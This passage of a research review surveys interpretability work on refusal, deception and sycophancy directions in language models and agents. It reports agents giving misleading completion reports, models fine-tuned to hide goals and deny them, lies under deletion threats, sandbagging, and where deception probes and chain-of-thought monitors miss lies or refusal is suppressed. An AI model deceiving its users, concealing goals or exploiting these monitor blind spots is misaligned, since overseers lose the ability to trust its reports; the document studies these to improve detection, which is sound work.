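Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on about 150 of 300 harmful prompts. With the patch, it no longer did so on about 36 of those 150. It made no call on roughly 22 of the 36, and a different call that broke no rule on roughly 14.

| Model | Unsafe calls before the patch, out of 300 prompts | Share prevented | Share replaced by a safe call | Share with no call |
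|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 12% | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 13% | 3% | 9% |

In every model, when patching prevented an unsafe call, the model more often made no call than a safe one. It seldom kept using the tool while leaving out the protected data or asking for the missing approval. This suggests that the direction mainly influences whether the model acts at all, rather than how safely it acts, and in four of the five models it does so in only a minority of cases. The researchers did not patch along a random direction for comparison, so the disturbance from patching may itself have prevented some of the calls.

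The patch may achieve so little because the model needs a stronger signal to refuse when it has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests with the same score along the harm direction in chat and with tools. Most of their models refused harmful requests in chat almost regardless of the score, but with tools they refused only those above a certain score. Among the third of requests with the lowest scores, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools.

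Suppose a model refuses in chat when the score exceeds 1, but with tools only when it exceeds 4. A request scores 3 in chat and 2.4 with tools. Patching raises the score with tools back to 3, which would be enough for a refusal in chat but not with tools. This explanation combines results from two studies that share only one model, and neither both patched the signal and measured the thresholds.

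Rodríguez and colleagues also found that chat and tool use differ in the feed-forward layers near the end of the network. They identified the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in each setting. In all seven models with a conventional architecture, switching off a setting's own neurons reduced its harm signal more than switching off the other setting's neurons or a matched random set. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. The same test on attention heads gave no consistent result. So the harm signal is present in both settings, but partly different neurons produce it. In most of the models they could compare, refusal during tool use was also easier to suppress than chat refusal, both by weak ablation and by adversarial text.

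### Steering and its cost

Gupta and colleagues also added the refusal direction at several strengths while the models had tools. The table shows the strengths at which the output stayed coherent. Each cell gives the rates without and with steering.

| Model and strength | Unsafe calls, harmful requests | Unsafe share of calls made | Tool use, benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 200 | 54% → 39% | 88% → 80% | 66% → 63% |
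| Qwen3-14B, 450 | 54% → 24% | 88% → 76% | 66% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B, 5 | 27% → 17% | 70% → 56% | 51% → 52% |
| Mistral 7B, 11 | 27% → 1% | 70% → 25% | 51% → 5% |
| Command R 7B, 49 | 12% → 4% | 96% → 88% | 42% → 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 12,162 | 12% → 4% | 77% → 78% | 39% → 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 9 | 52% → 36% | 67% → 73% | 93% → 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 20 | 52% → 2% | 67% → 80% | 93% → 12% |

Steering hard enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also made the models nearly useless as agents. Mistral and Llama lost about nine in ten of their benign calls. Qwen3-14B stopped making nearly all of its unsafe calls only at a strength where half of its outputs were broken.

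Weak steering did better. In Mistral it removed over a third of the unsafe calls without reducing benign tool use. In Command R it removed two-thirds, though refusals of benign requests rose from 3% to 18%. The unsafe share of the remaining calls also fell somewhat in Mistral and Qwen3-14B, so the direction has some influence on how safely those two models act. In Gemma and Llama that share did not fall, and the models only made fewer calls.

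Ablating the direction gave similar results. It raised the share of harmful prompts that led to a tool call by 5 to 10 percentage points in Mistral and Command R. It lowered that share in Llama and in Qwen3-14B, which had also refused more often in chat after ablation. Across these four models, 64–78% of the tool calls made after ablation were unsafe.

Nawal and colleagues used a similar method and got mixed results. They computed a text-refusal direction with the tool removed, then steered along it at the point where the model decides whether to fetch the page. Compared with a random direction, this lowered the rate of calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo 12B, 33 in Hermes 3 8B and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other three models, the rate under the control was already too high or too low for the test to show much. The researchers chose the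 steering strength separately for each model, so the effect sizes are hard to compare.

They also trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign examples, none of which involved a tool. Tool calls on new harmful requests then fell by 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes and 62 in Mistral Nemo, while all three kept at least 95% of their benign calls. In the other four models, the training reduced benign tool use or caused other faults, such as repeated call markers. Training a model to refuse in words can therefore also make it less likely to call tools for harmful requests, though each model was trained only once.

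### Is it the tool, the wording or the format?

Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts named specific tools and asked the model to use them, while their chat prompts never mentioned tools. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the wording of the prompts rather than from tool calling itself.

Rodríguez and colleagues separated these steps. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test for agents, and kept the text of each request fixed while changing the surrounding instructions and the available tools. Telling a model that it was an autonomous assistant, without giving it tools, changed refusal by less than nine percentage points in either direction. Making the tools visible but telling the model to answer in prose lowered refusal in all eight models and accounted for 23–62% of the total fall. Adding an instruction to call the tools produced the rest. Llama 3.1 8B refused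 94% of requests in chat, 55% with tools visible and 10% when told to use them. The comparison is still imperfect because a judge model scored the chat replies, while a program checked for tool calls.

A tool call also has a rigid format that leaves no room for an apology, and answer format can affect refusal even without tools. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They asked each question twice, once with four options and an instruction to give only a letter, and once as an open question. The models almost never refused when they had to give a letter, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time in open form. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused.

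Llama's activations for the open-ended questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11–0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The pattern was weak in Qwen3-8B, which had refused few questions.

The researchers then varied the instructions. When the prompt contained only the question and options, Llama's probability of opening with "I", the usual first word of its refusals, was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to answer with a single letter cut this to about 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Describing the task as multiple choice, without an instruction to give a letter, left most of the refusal in place.

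An instruction to write only a letter makes any other first word less likely, so this drop alone does not show that the format interferes with refusal inside the model. A test on the attention heads gives somewhat better evidence. When the researchers switched off the ten heads that most promoted the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. The effect is small and did not appear in Qwen3-8B.

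The required output format probably explains part of why models refuse less when they have tools. An instruction to issue a call pushes the model towards a fixed kind of output, much as an instruction to answer with a letter does. But format cannot explain the whole drop, because Rodríguez and colleagues saw refusal fall when tools were visible and the model was supposed to answer in prose. In the multiple-choice test, showing the options without demanding a letter left refusal high.

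### Longer runs

These internal measurements all come from the first decision after a request. No published study appears to have measured the refusal direction throughout a run in which an agent makes several tool calls and reads the results. The available evidence on longer runs is behavioural.

Rodríguez and colleagues ran eight models on AgentHarm tasks over many turns and compared how often they refused with their refusal rates in a single exchange. The two rates differed by 6 points on average, neither was consistently higher, and each model mostly refused the same requests in both tests. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, refusing 8% of requests in a single exchange and 32% over a full run. The prompts and tools also differed between the two tests. For most of these models, a single exchange gives a reasonable estimate of how often they refuse, but that does not establish that the internal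 signal stays the same.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that process both images and text refused harmful requests less often with tools than without. The researchers attribute this partly to the harmful request becoming less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals. If this explanation is right, the score along the refusal direction should fall as tool results accumulate and recover when the request is repeated.

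## Honesty and deception directions in reasoning models and agents

Unlike a refusal, a lie often can't be identified from a model's output alone, because the same sentence can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Researchers therefore want to detect dishonesty from the model's activations, and work on chat models suggested that this was possible.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, so that one direction separates true statements from false ones. The paper computed this direction as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, a method it calls mass-mean probing. Interventions on the activations supported the result.

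*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a truth direction forms. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell the two apart predicts the rest of a passage better. In the paper's one-layer toy model, the network memorised individual facts within a few training steps and learned to separate true from false much later. On this account, a truth direction describes the text in the model's context and need not show whether a model that writes a false sentence knows it is false.

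### False statements, lies and misleading reports

A lie is a statement that conflicts with what the speaker believes, even if it happens to be true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls this a knowing falsehood. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is lying when it says "Canberra", while its answer "Sydney" would be false but not a lie. By the same definition, agreeing with a user is a lie when the model believes the user is wrong.

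A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. The model made the additions, gave up on the removals, marked the task as complete and reported only the additions.

Calling a model's statement a lie requires evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds: the fact appears in the conversation, for instance in a tool result; the model gives the opposite answer once the pressure to lie is gone; or the model had to learn the fact in training. Lies of the first kind can be spotted from the transcript alone, but spotting the other two, which the researchers call introspective falsehoods, requires some knowledge of the model itself.

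The best-known probe for lies in chat models comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is trained. The model reads the same simple fact after an instruction to pretend to be honest and again after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. A logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the fact. The probe skips the last five tokens of the response so that it cannot rely on how the sentence ends. It is therefore meant to detect an intention to deceive rather than falsehood, which the truth direction detects.

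Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on much more complicated behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Its AUROC was above 0.96, but it also flagged some honest responses. Parrack and colleagues later found that similar probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly respond to any departure from plain factual speech.

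### One probe on several kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects lies that open models generated for different reasons and about different things. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a range of probes on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. The probes' training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate collection of deceptive replies. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic-regression probe at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The last column shows a probe that was trained and tested on the same dataset and reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

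| What the model lies about | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, after an instruction to convince the user (for example, that it is human) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
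| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The probe worked fairly well on lies the model was instructed to tell. On the last dataset, it ranked honest answers above lies about 86% of the time. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the original benchmark reported an AUROC of 0.12 on the same dataset with a different probe and model.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a safety-driven denial in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to associate deception with misbehaviour in general. In this dataset, the lie is a denial of hazardous knowledge, which sounds like a well-behaved refusal, while the honest answer admits to the knowledge. Such a probe would therefore score the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. Reversing its sign would correct the ranking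 on this dataset but make it wrong on the first one.

Natarajan and colleagues looked for the source of such failures by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

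They then tested probes on ten deception datasets. With the original instructions, the average AUROC was 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on a small validation set, raised it to 0.721. They also tested a set of probes whose instructions each described a type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Picking the best of these for each dataset gave 0.797. That last figure is optimistic because the researchers made each choice after seeing the test scores, but in synthetic tests with a known type of deception, probes matched to that type also often beat the original.

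Some individual results were poor. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374 for known facts, and instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. On deliberate underperformance, the same method reached only 0.518 in Gemma 2 9B, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported more than 0.96. These two underperformance results use responses from different models, so they are only loosely comparable, but they show that the probe did not work well in every model, even among chat models.

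Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These scores are an upper limit, because such probes can exploit quirks of a dataset. Still, they suggest that the activations usually contain enough information to separate honest responses from deceptive ones, and that probes fail because a direction learned from one kind of lie does not reliably detect another. If an older honesty probe fails in a reasoning model or an agent, the cause may therefore be the kind of lie rather than the reasoning or the tools.

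### A deception vector in QwQ-32B

In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) computed new directions for deception in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 64 layers. Their first experiment used 5,497 statements about cities, companies, animals and similar subjects. The system prompt contained a statement, and the user then asked a yes-or-no question about it.

The prompt had three versions. The threat version told the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would keep running if it lied. The neutral version did not mention lying, and the option version said that the model could always choose to lie or be honest. Under threat, the model gave false answers at least 60% of the time in every category of statement.

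To extract a direction, Wang and colleagues used linear artificial tomography, a method that Zou and colleagues had introduced in 2023. For each of 400 statements, they took the activation at the last token of the threat prompt and subtracted the activation at the last token of the neutral prompt:

c(s) = a_threat(s) − a_neutral(s)

The vector for a layer is the first principal component of these differences, the axis along which they are most spread out. How closely it matches the difference in means can depend on whether the mean is subtracted first. For example, the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a mean of (4, 0). Measured from zero, they are most spread out along the first coordinate, so the component lies along the same axis as the mean. If the mean is subtracted first, only the second coordinate varies, so the component is at right angles to the difference in means.

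The researchers scored new prompts by the cosine similarity between the prompts' activations and the vector, and report 89% detection accuracy. But they tested the classifier on threat prompts and option prompts, using activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. A classifier that only detected the threat would do well on this test. To show that the vector tracks lying, they would need to compare lies with honest answers under the same threat. The model gave both in that condition, so they could have made this comparison.

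Steering provides better evidence. With the option prompt, the unmodified model never lied. When Wang and colleagues added the vector to layers 39 to 55 at a strength of 15, the model gave false answers 40% of the time and broke the required format in another 8% of responses. They chose this strength by trial and error.

With yes-or-no questions, however, an intervention that only scrambled the answers would make about half of them false, which is not far from 40%. The published transcripts are evidence against pure scrambling, since the steered model reasons at length about whether to lie. Steering with a random vector of the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. The result also covers only a prompt that raises the possibility of lying and states the truth outright, so it does not show that the vector produces lies when the prompt doesn't mention lying.

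In two of the four steered transcripts, QwQ's chain of thought ends with the honest answer, but the model then gives the false one. In one, the chain of thought concludes that the model must say that Malawi is a country, but the model answers "No". A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have classified both answers as honest. Yang and colleagues found something similar for refusal in the distilled Llama, where steering changed some answers even with the written reasoning held fixed.

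In a second, role-play experiment, the system prompt gave the model a job and a secret, such as being a building contractor who ignores load-bearing requirements, and the user then asked an awkward question. This time the vector came from contrasting an instruction to be honest with a prompt that gave the model the option to lie. DeepSeek-V3 rated each answer from 0 (truthful) to 1 (deceptive). The average was 0.70 with the prompt that allowed lying, 0.59 after steering towards honesty and 0.83 after steering away from it. Telling the model to be honest gave 0.53, so steering had about two-thirds of the instruction's effect, and answers remained fairly deceptive on average in both cases.

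Earlier studies of instructed lying found that the difference between a model's activations for true and false statements reverses in the late layers when the model lies. Wang and colleagues saw no reversal in the reasoning model QwQ. Under threat, its activations for true and false statements instead drew closer together in the last layers. The researchers suggest that this reflects the model's conflict over the threat. Where the activations were measured may matter as much, because at the end of the prompt a chat model is about to answer, whereas QwQ is about to start reasoning.

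### Reasoning and the stability of honest answers

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning affects honesty in models that, unlike Wang and colleagues' model, were not pushed towards lying. They gave models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option, such as whether to correct a manager who praises the user for a teammate's work. The honest option came with a loss, in this case a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models chose either immediately or after reasoning for up to 64 sentences.

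Most of the models, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, were ordinary assistants prompted to reason. They favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning made honesty more likely in every family, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which has built-in reasoning, also became more honest when it reasoned, though how much it reasoned made little difference.

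Yuan and colleagues argue that the reasoning in the chain of thought cannot fully explain this. They asked another model to predict the final choice from chains cut off before the decision became explicit. It identified 97% of the chains that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception, which they describe as no better than chance. That description understates how predictive the reasoning was. In their balanced sample, the predictor labelled only about 3% of honest chains as deceptive, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. It could foresee roughly half of the deceptive choices from the reasoning but mistook the rest for honest ones.

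Their own explanation is that honest answers occupy large, stable regions of the activation space, while deceptive answers occupy smaller ones that the model easily leaves as it reasons. As evidence, they show that rewording a dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding random noise to the activations reverses deceptive choices far more often than honest ones.

This pattern would appear even without any special geometry. If a model chose honesty 80% of the time on every dilemma, sampling again would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones. The flip rates therefore mostly reflect that honesty is the more common choice.

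A second test avoids this problem by comparing equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers. The researchers took pairs of chains that led to the same choice and recorded the last-layer activations just before each answer. They then moved in small steps from one activation to the other, checking whether the model would still give that answer. Gemma 3 12B kept its answer along all 192 paths between honest answers but only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones, which suggests that the deceptive answers occupy separate regions. Qwen3 4B kept its answer along every path of both kinds. With strong noise added, it did so along 172 honest and 164 deceptive paths, a difference small enough to be chance.

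An honesty direction could still exist if deceptive activations form several islands, since the islands could all lie on the same side of a boundary. But a difference in means points towards the average deceptive activation, which can fall in the gap between islands. Steering towards that point might work less well than the direction's accuracy as a probe suggests. Yuan and colleagues did not extract or steer along a direction, so this remains untested. They also measured what a model advises a person to do, which may differ from what it says when its own interests appear to be at stake, as in Wang and colleagues' threat prompts.

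### Misleading reports by agents

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 477 everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email, shopping and payments. Each task adds pressure that makes an honest report less attractive, such as an order from a supposed authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but told the user it had deleted all eligible threads.

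A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, using three labels: falsification, concealment and equivocation. Falsification is making an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Concealment is leaving out an important fact that the agent already knew, and equivocation is describing such a fact evasively. Only concealment and equivocation require evidence that the agent knew about the problem, so some falsifications may be careless mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

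The researchers then trained a logistic-regression probe for each label. Outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models such as Gemini, so the researchers fed the finished transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations at layer 27. They trained the probes on judged runs and added synthetic dialogues because real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce. A run's score was the highest probe score on any token the agent wrote.

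On 332 real Gemini runs, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, and the three probes combined had an AUROC of 0.943. The table shows how many deceptive runs they caught at different alarm thresholds.

| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsification runs caught | Runs with any of the three labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 7 of 39 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 14 of 39 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 29 of 39 |

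An AUROC of 0.979 and a catch rate of 19% can both be correct because AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a strict alarm depends only on the few highest-scoring honest runs. The 37 deceptive runs, which contain falsification, and the 295 honest runs, which don't, form 10,915 pairs. An AUROC of 0.979 means that the honest run scores higher in about 229 of them. If seven honest runs each outscored the same 30 deceptive runs and every other pair were in the right order, there would be 210 wrong pairs and the AUROC would be 0.981. But to allow only two false alarms, the threshold would have to be above five of those seven honest runs, and therefore above the 30 deceptive runs. The alarm would then catch only the other seven deceptive runs, or 19% of the 37.

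The benchmark's false-alarm rates are also per turn, while its catch rates are per run. Runs averaged 16 turns across the nine agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. If false alarms were independent across turns, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would flag 15% of honest 16-turn runs, and one with a 5% rate would flag 56%.

If the AUROC covers the same runs and scores, it rules out the first of these figures. At the strictest threshold, every honest run that sets off the alarm outscores all 30 deceptive runs that the alarm misses. The AUROC implies about 229 pairs in which an honest run outscores a deceptive one, so at most seven honest runs (2.4%) can set off the alarm. The false alarms are therefore probably concentrated in a few runs. This limit doesn't apply at the 5% setting, where the alarm catches all 37 deceptive runs but could also interrupt a large share of honest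 work.

Zhang and colleagues trained new probes on this kind of data, so their results don't show whether a chat-era honesty direction works in an agent. They applied the probes to the activations of a second model as it processed Gemini's text. Those activations can reflect only what the transcript contains, such as a clash between a tool's error message and a claim of success, so the results also don't show that Gemini's own activations reveal its deception. This method can be useful for monitoring a closed model, but the natural alternative is to have an ordinary language model read the same transcript. Only two deceptive runs in the test lacked a falsification label, so the results provide very little evidence about concealment and equivocation.

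The labels depend on the benchmark and the judge. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same agents on another set of tasks, with Claude Fable 5 as the judge. The rates for long tasks are from their benchmark.

| Agent | Deceptive runs, Zhang and colleagues | Long tasks, no added inducement | Long tasks, with inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 58% | 83% |
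| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% | 1.5% | 48% |

The order of the two agents reverses. Xu and colleagues checked 100 judgments against human annotators and found 97% agreement, so the judge's errors alone probably don't explain a gap this large. The benchmarks also use different tasks and different definitions of deception, and Xu and colleagues count misleading actions as well as statements. A probe trained on either set of labels would learn to detect deception as that benchmark defines it.

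### Probes on the agent's own activations

Hollinsworth and colleagues read the internal state of the acting model itself. They trained new probes on nine open models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families, using a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. Most of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. Only 5.5% contain any reasoning, and nearly all of the falsehoods contradict either something stated in the conversation or a well-known fact. Applying the probes to agents that reason therefore tests whether the probes generalise, although each model has its own newly trained probe.

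In the agent tests, a model worked on an ordinary task and in some runs was also told to carry out a hidden side task. After each tool call, the researchers appended a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in "Yes" on one pass and "No" on another, and took the difference between the probe's scores. "No" is a lie if the agent has just worked on the side task; otherwise "Yes" is false. Taking the difference cancels anything in the context that would raise both scores.

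The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions. The gap was much wider at a 1% false-alarm rate per step, where the best probe in the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a Kimi K3 monitor did. Two detectors with similar AUROCs can thus differ greatly at a strict threshold. However, the researchers set this threshold on the test data, while an operator would have to choose it in advance.

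The comparison also favours the probes in one respect, because the language-model monitors could not read the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, which contained the hidden instruction. The agent's activations can carry information from that prompt. Detecting the instruction would not be enough to separate honest from deceptive steps, because the honest steps in the test include those an agent took before starting its side task. But if an agent formed a harmful goal without any instruction, its activations would have no such text to draw on.

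For most of the larger models, averaging simple linear honesty probes over several layers worked almost as well as using more complex probes, with AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. The gap was larger in Kimi K3, where the averaged linear probes reached 0.89 and the best complex probes 0.98.

More training data also kept improving the results, up to the full set of about 153,000 examples. Moustafa and colleagues had found that mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best probe, but they had only 1,000 such examples. Variety may help only with enough examples of each kind. Alternatively, the follow-up question may help by turning many different lies into the same simple one, a false "yes" or "no".

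The hardest tests used lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues took eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and compared these denials with honest denials of goals the model did not have. The AUROC for separating the two was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. They argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal when asked. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance.

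A much simpler method did about as well on these eight models. After a denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two replies:

score = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

A model might still say "Yes" almost every time, but with a probability of 0.95 after a lie and 0.999 after an honest answer. The score would then be about −2.9 after the lie and −6.9 after the honest answer, which is enough to tell them apart. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this score and 0.908 for the complex probe that the researchers examined most closely. So the models' output probabilities contained much of the information that the probe detected.

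One of the eight versions behaved differently depending on whether its system prompt described the user as an enterprise or a free-tier customer. When enterprise customers asked about renting computing power, it steered them towards a fictional company, and it denied doing so. The probe flagged 94% of these denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. With free-tier users, the model behaved normally and also denied having the goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the model may not believe it has the goal when it is in its free-tier role. If so, the probe was right not to flag the denials, but an auditor who questioned the model only in that role would not have found the goal.

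## Sycophancy directions before and during reasoning

Sycophancy includes lies, such as agreeing with a user the model believes is wrong, but also behaviour that involves no false statement. A model may drop a correct answer when the user doubts it, or accept a wrong answer that the user suggests along with the question. In both cases, researchers can first check that the model knows the correct answer. They cannot do this when a model sides with a user's political views or calls the user brilliant, because opinions and compliments have no correct answer.

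### Steering chat models towards agreement

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known chat result, which concerns opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 multiple-choice questions for Llama 2 Chat. In a typical question, the user describes their background and asks which of two statements the model agrees with. The researchers made two prompts from each question, one ending with the letter of the answer that suits the user and the other with the letter of the alternative. They then computed the difference between the two sets' mean residual stream activations at that letter. Because the prompts in a pair differ only in that letter, the topic of the question cancels out.

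They added or subtracted the vector at one layer, at every token after the prompt, and measured the average probability of the sycophantic answer on 50 new questions. In the 13B model, subtracting the vector lowered this probability from 0.63 to 0.56. Adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60, when it should have raised it. In the 7B model, the probability fell from 0.69 to 0.54 after subtraction and to 0.62 after addition. The method could work in these models, since a vector for willingness to accept correction raised the probability of the matching answers in the 13B model from 0.57 to 0.83.

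On open questions, subtracting the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy, and adding it slightly increased it. GPT-4 rated the 7B model's answers 0.58 out of 10 for sycophancy without steering, 0.26 after subtraction and 1.26 after addition. In the 13B model, subtraction raised the average probability of the correct answer on TruthfulQA from 0.60 to 0.62 but lowered it on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.63 to 0.58. The baseline from chat models is therefore much weaker for sycophancy than for refusal.

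### Reading and steering attention heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when challenged. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, then had the user express doubt and ask whether the model was sure. They measured sycophancy as the share of correct first answers that turned into wrong second answers.

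The researchers trained separate probes on the residual stream, the output of the feed-forward layers and each attention head. In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best feed-forward probe 97.3%. Some of this accuracy may come from wording. In the published example pair, only the sycophantic reply opens with an apology, so a probe applied to the reply could be detecting the apology rather than sycophancy.

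The researchers next steered away from sycophancy along the probe directions. The table shows the sycophancy rate.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, feed-forward parts | 43.9% | 44.4% |
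| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that the probe direction in this work had limited success in steering. That is true of the residual stream and the feed-forward parts. Steering there with the probe direction did no better in Llama than using a random direction in the attention heads, and it barely changed Gemma. Steering the attention heads worked better.

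It is hard to tell how much steering helped Gemma. The published percentages match a test set of 164 questions, on which Gemma gave up 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Gemma also gave 18 more correct second answers after steering, but ten of these were on questions it had first got wrong, so the vector did more than help it keep correct answers. The evidence is stronger for Llama, which gave up 44 of 85 correct answers without steering and 21 of 84 with it. With a random direction, it gave up 38 of 89, so about a third of the improvement might come from any disturbance of those heads. On two other question sets, steering the heads lowered the rate by 1 to 8 percentage points.

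Attention heads are a plausible place to find sycophancy because they carry information between tokens. Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate. The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, while the others spread their attention over the whole conversation.

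They also compared their direction with a truthfulness direction that Li and colleagues had found in attention heads, and the average cosine similarity between the two was −0.22. Steering Gemma along the truthfulness direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave up a correct one. A vector that makes a model more accurate may therefore do little to stop it from giving up correct answers.

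### One direction or several

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user share a direction. They wrote short exchanges in which a user makes a claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, and the reply agrees or disagrees, with or without praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when the user made no claim. They then computed difference-in-means directions from activations at the end of the replies for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim (sycophantic agreement), agreeing with a true one (genuine agreement), and praise.

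In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two agreement directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a similarity below 0.2 throughout. Steering was also selective. Averaged over layers, steering with the sycophantic agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the other two behaviours by no more than about 1 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and agreement by up to 7.9.

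Praise clearly has its own direction in these tests, although the measure of it is narrow. The researchers made the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and classified the adjective it chose. The split between the two kinds of agreement has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose the model represents only whether a reply agrees with the user, as 1 or −1, and whether the reply is true, as t or −t. If agreement and disagreement with true and false claims are equally common, the difference in means points along (1, −t) for sycophantic agreement and (1, t) for genuine agreement. Their cosine similarity is then

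(1 − t²) / (1 + t²)

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the reply is true, t is close to 0 and the similarity is close to 1. When truth counts as much as agreement, t is 1 and the similarity is 0. The observed similarity of 0.07 means t is about 0.93.

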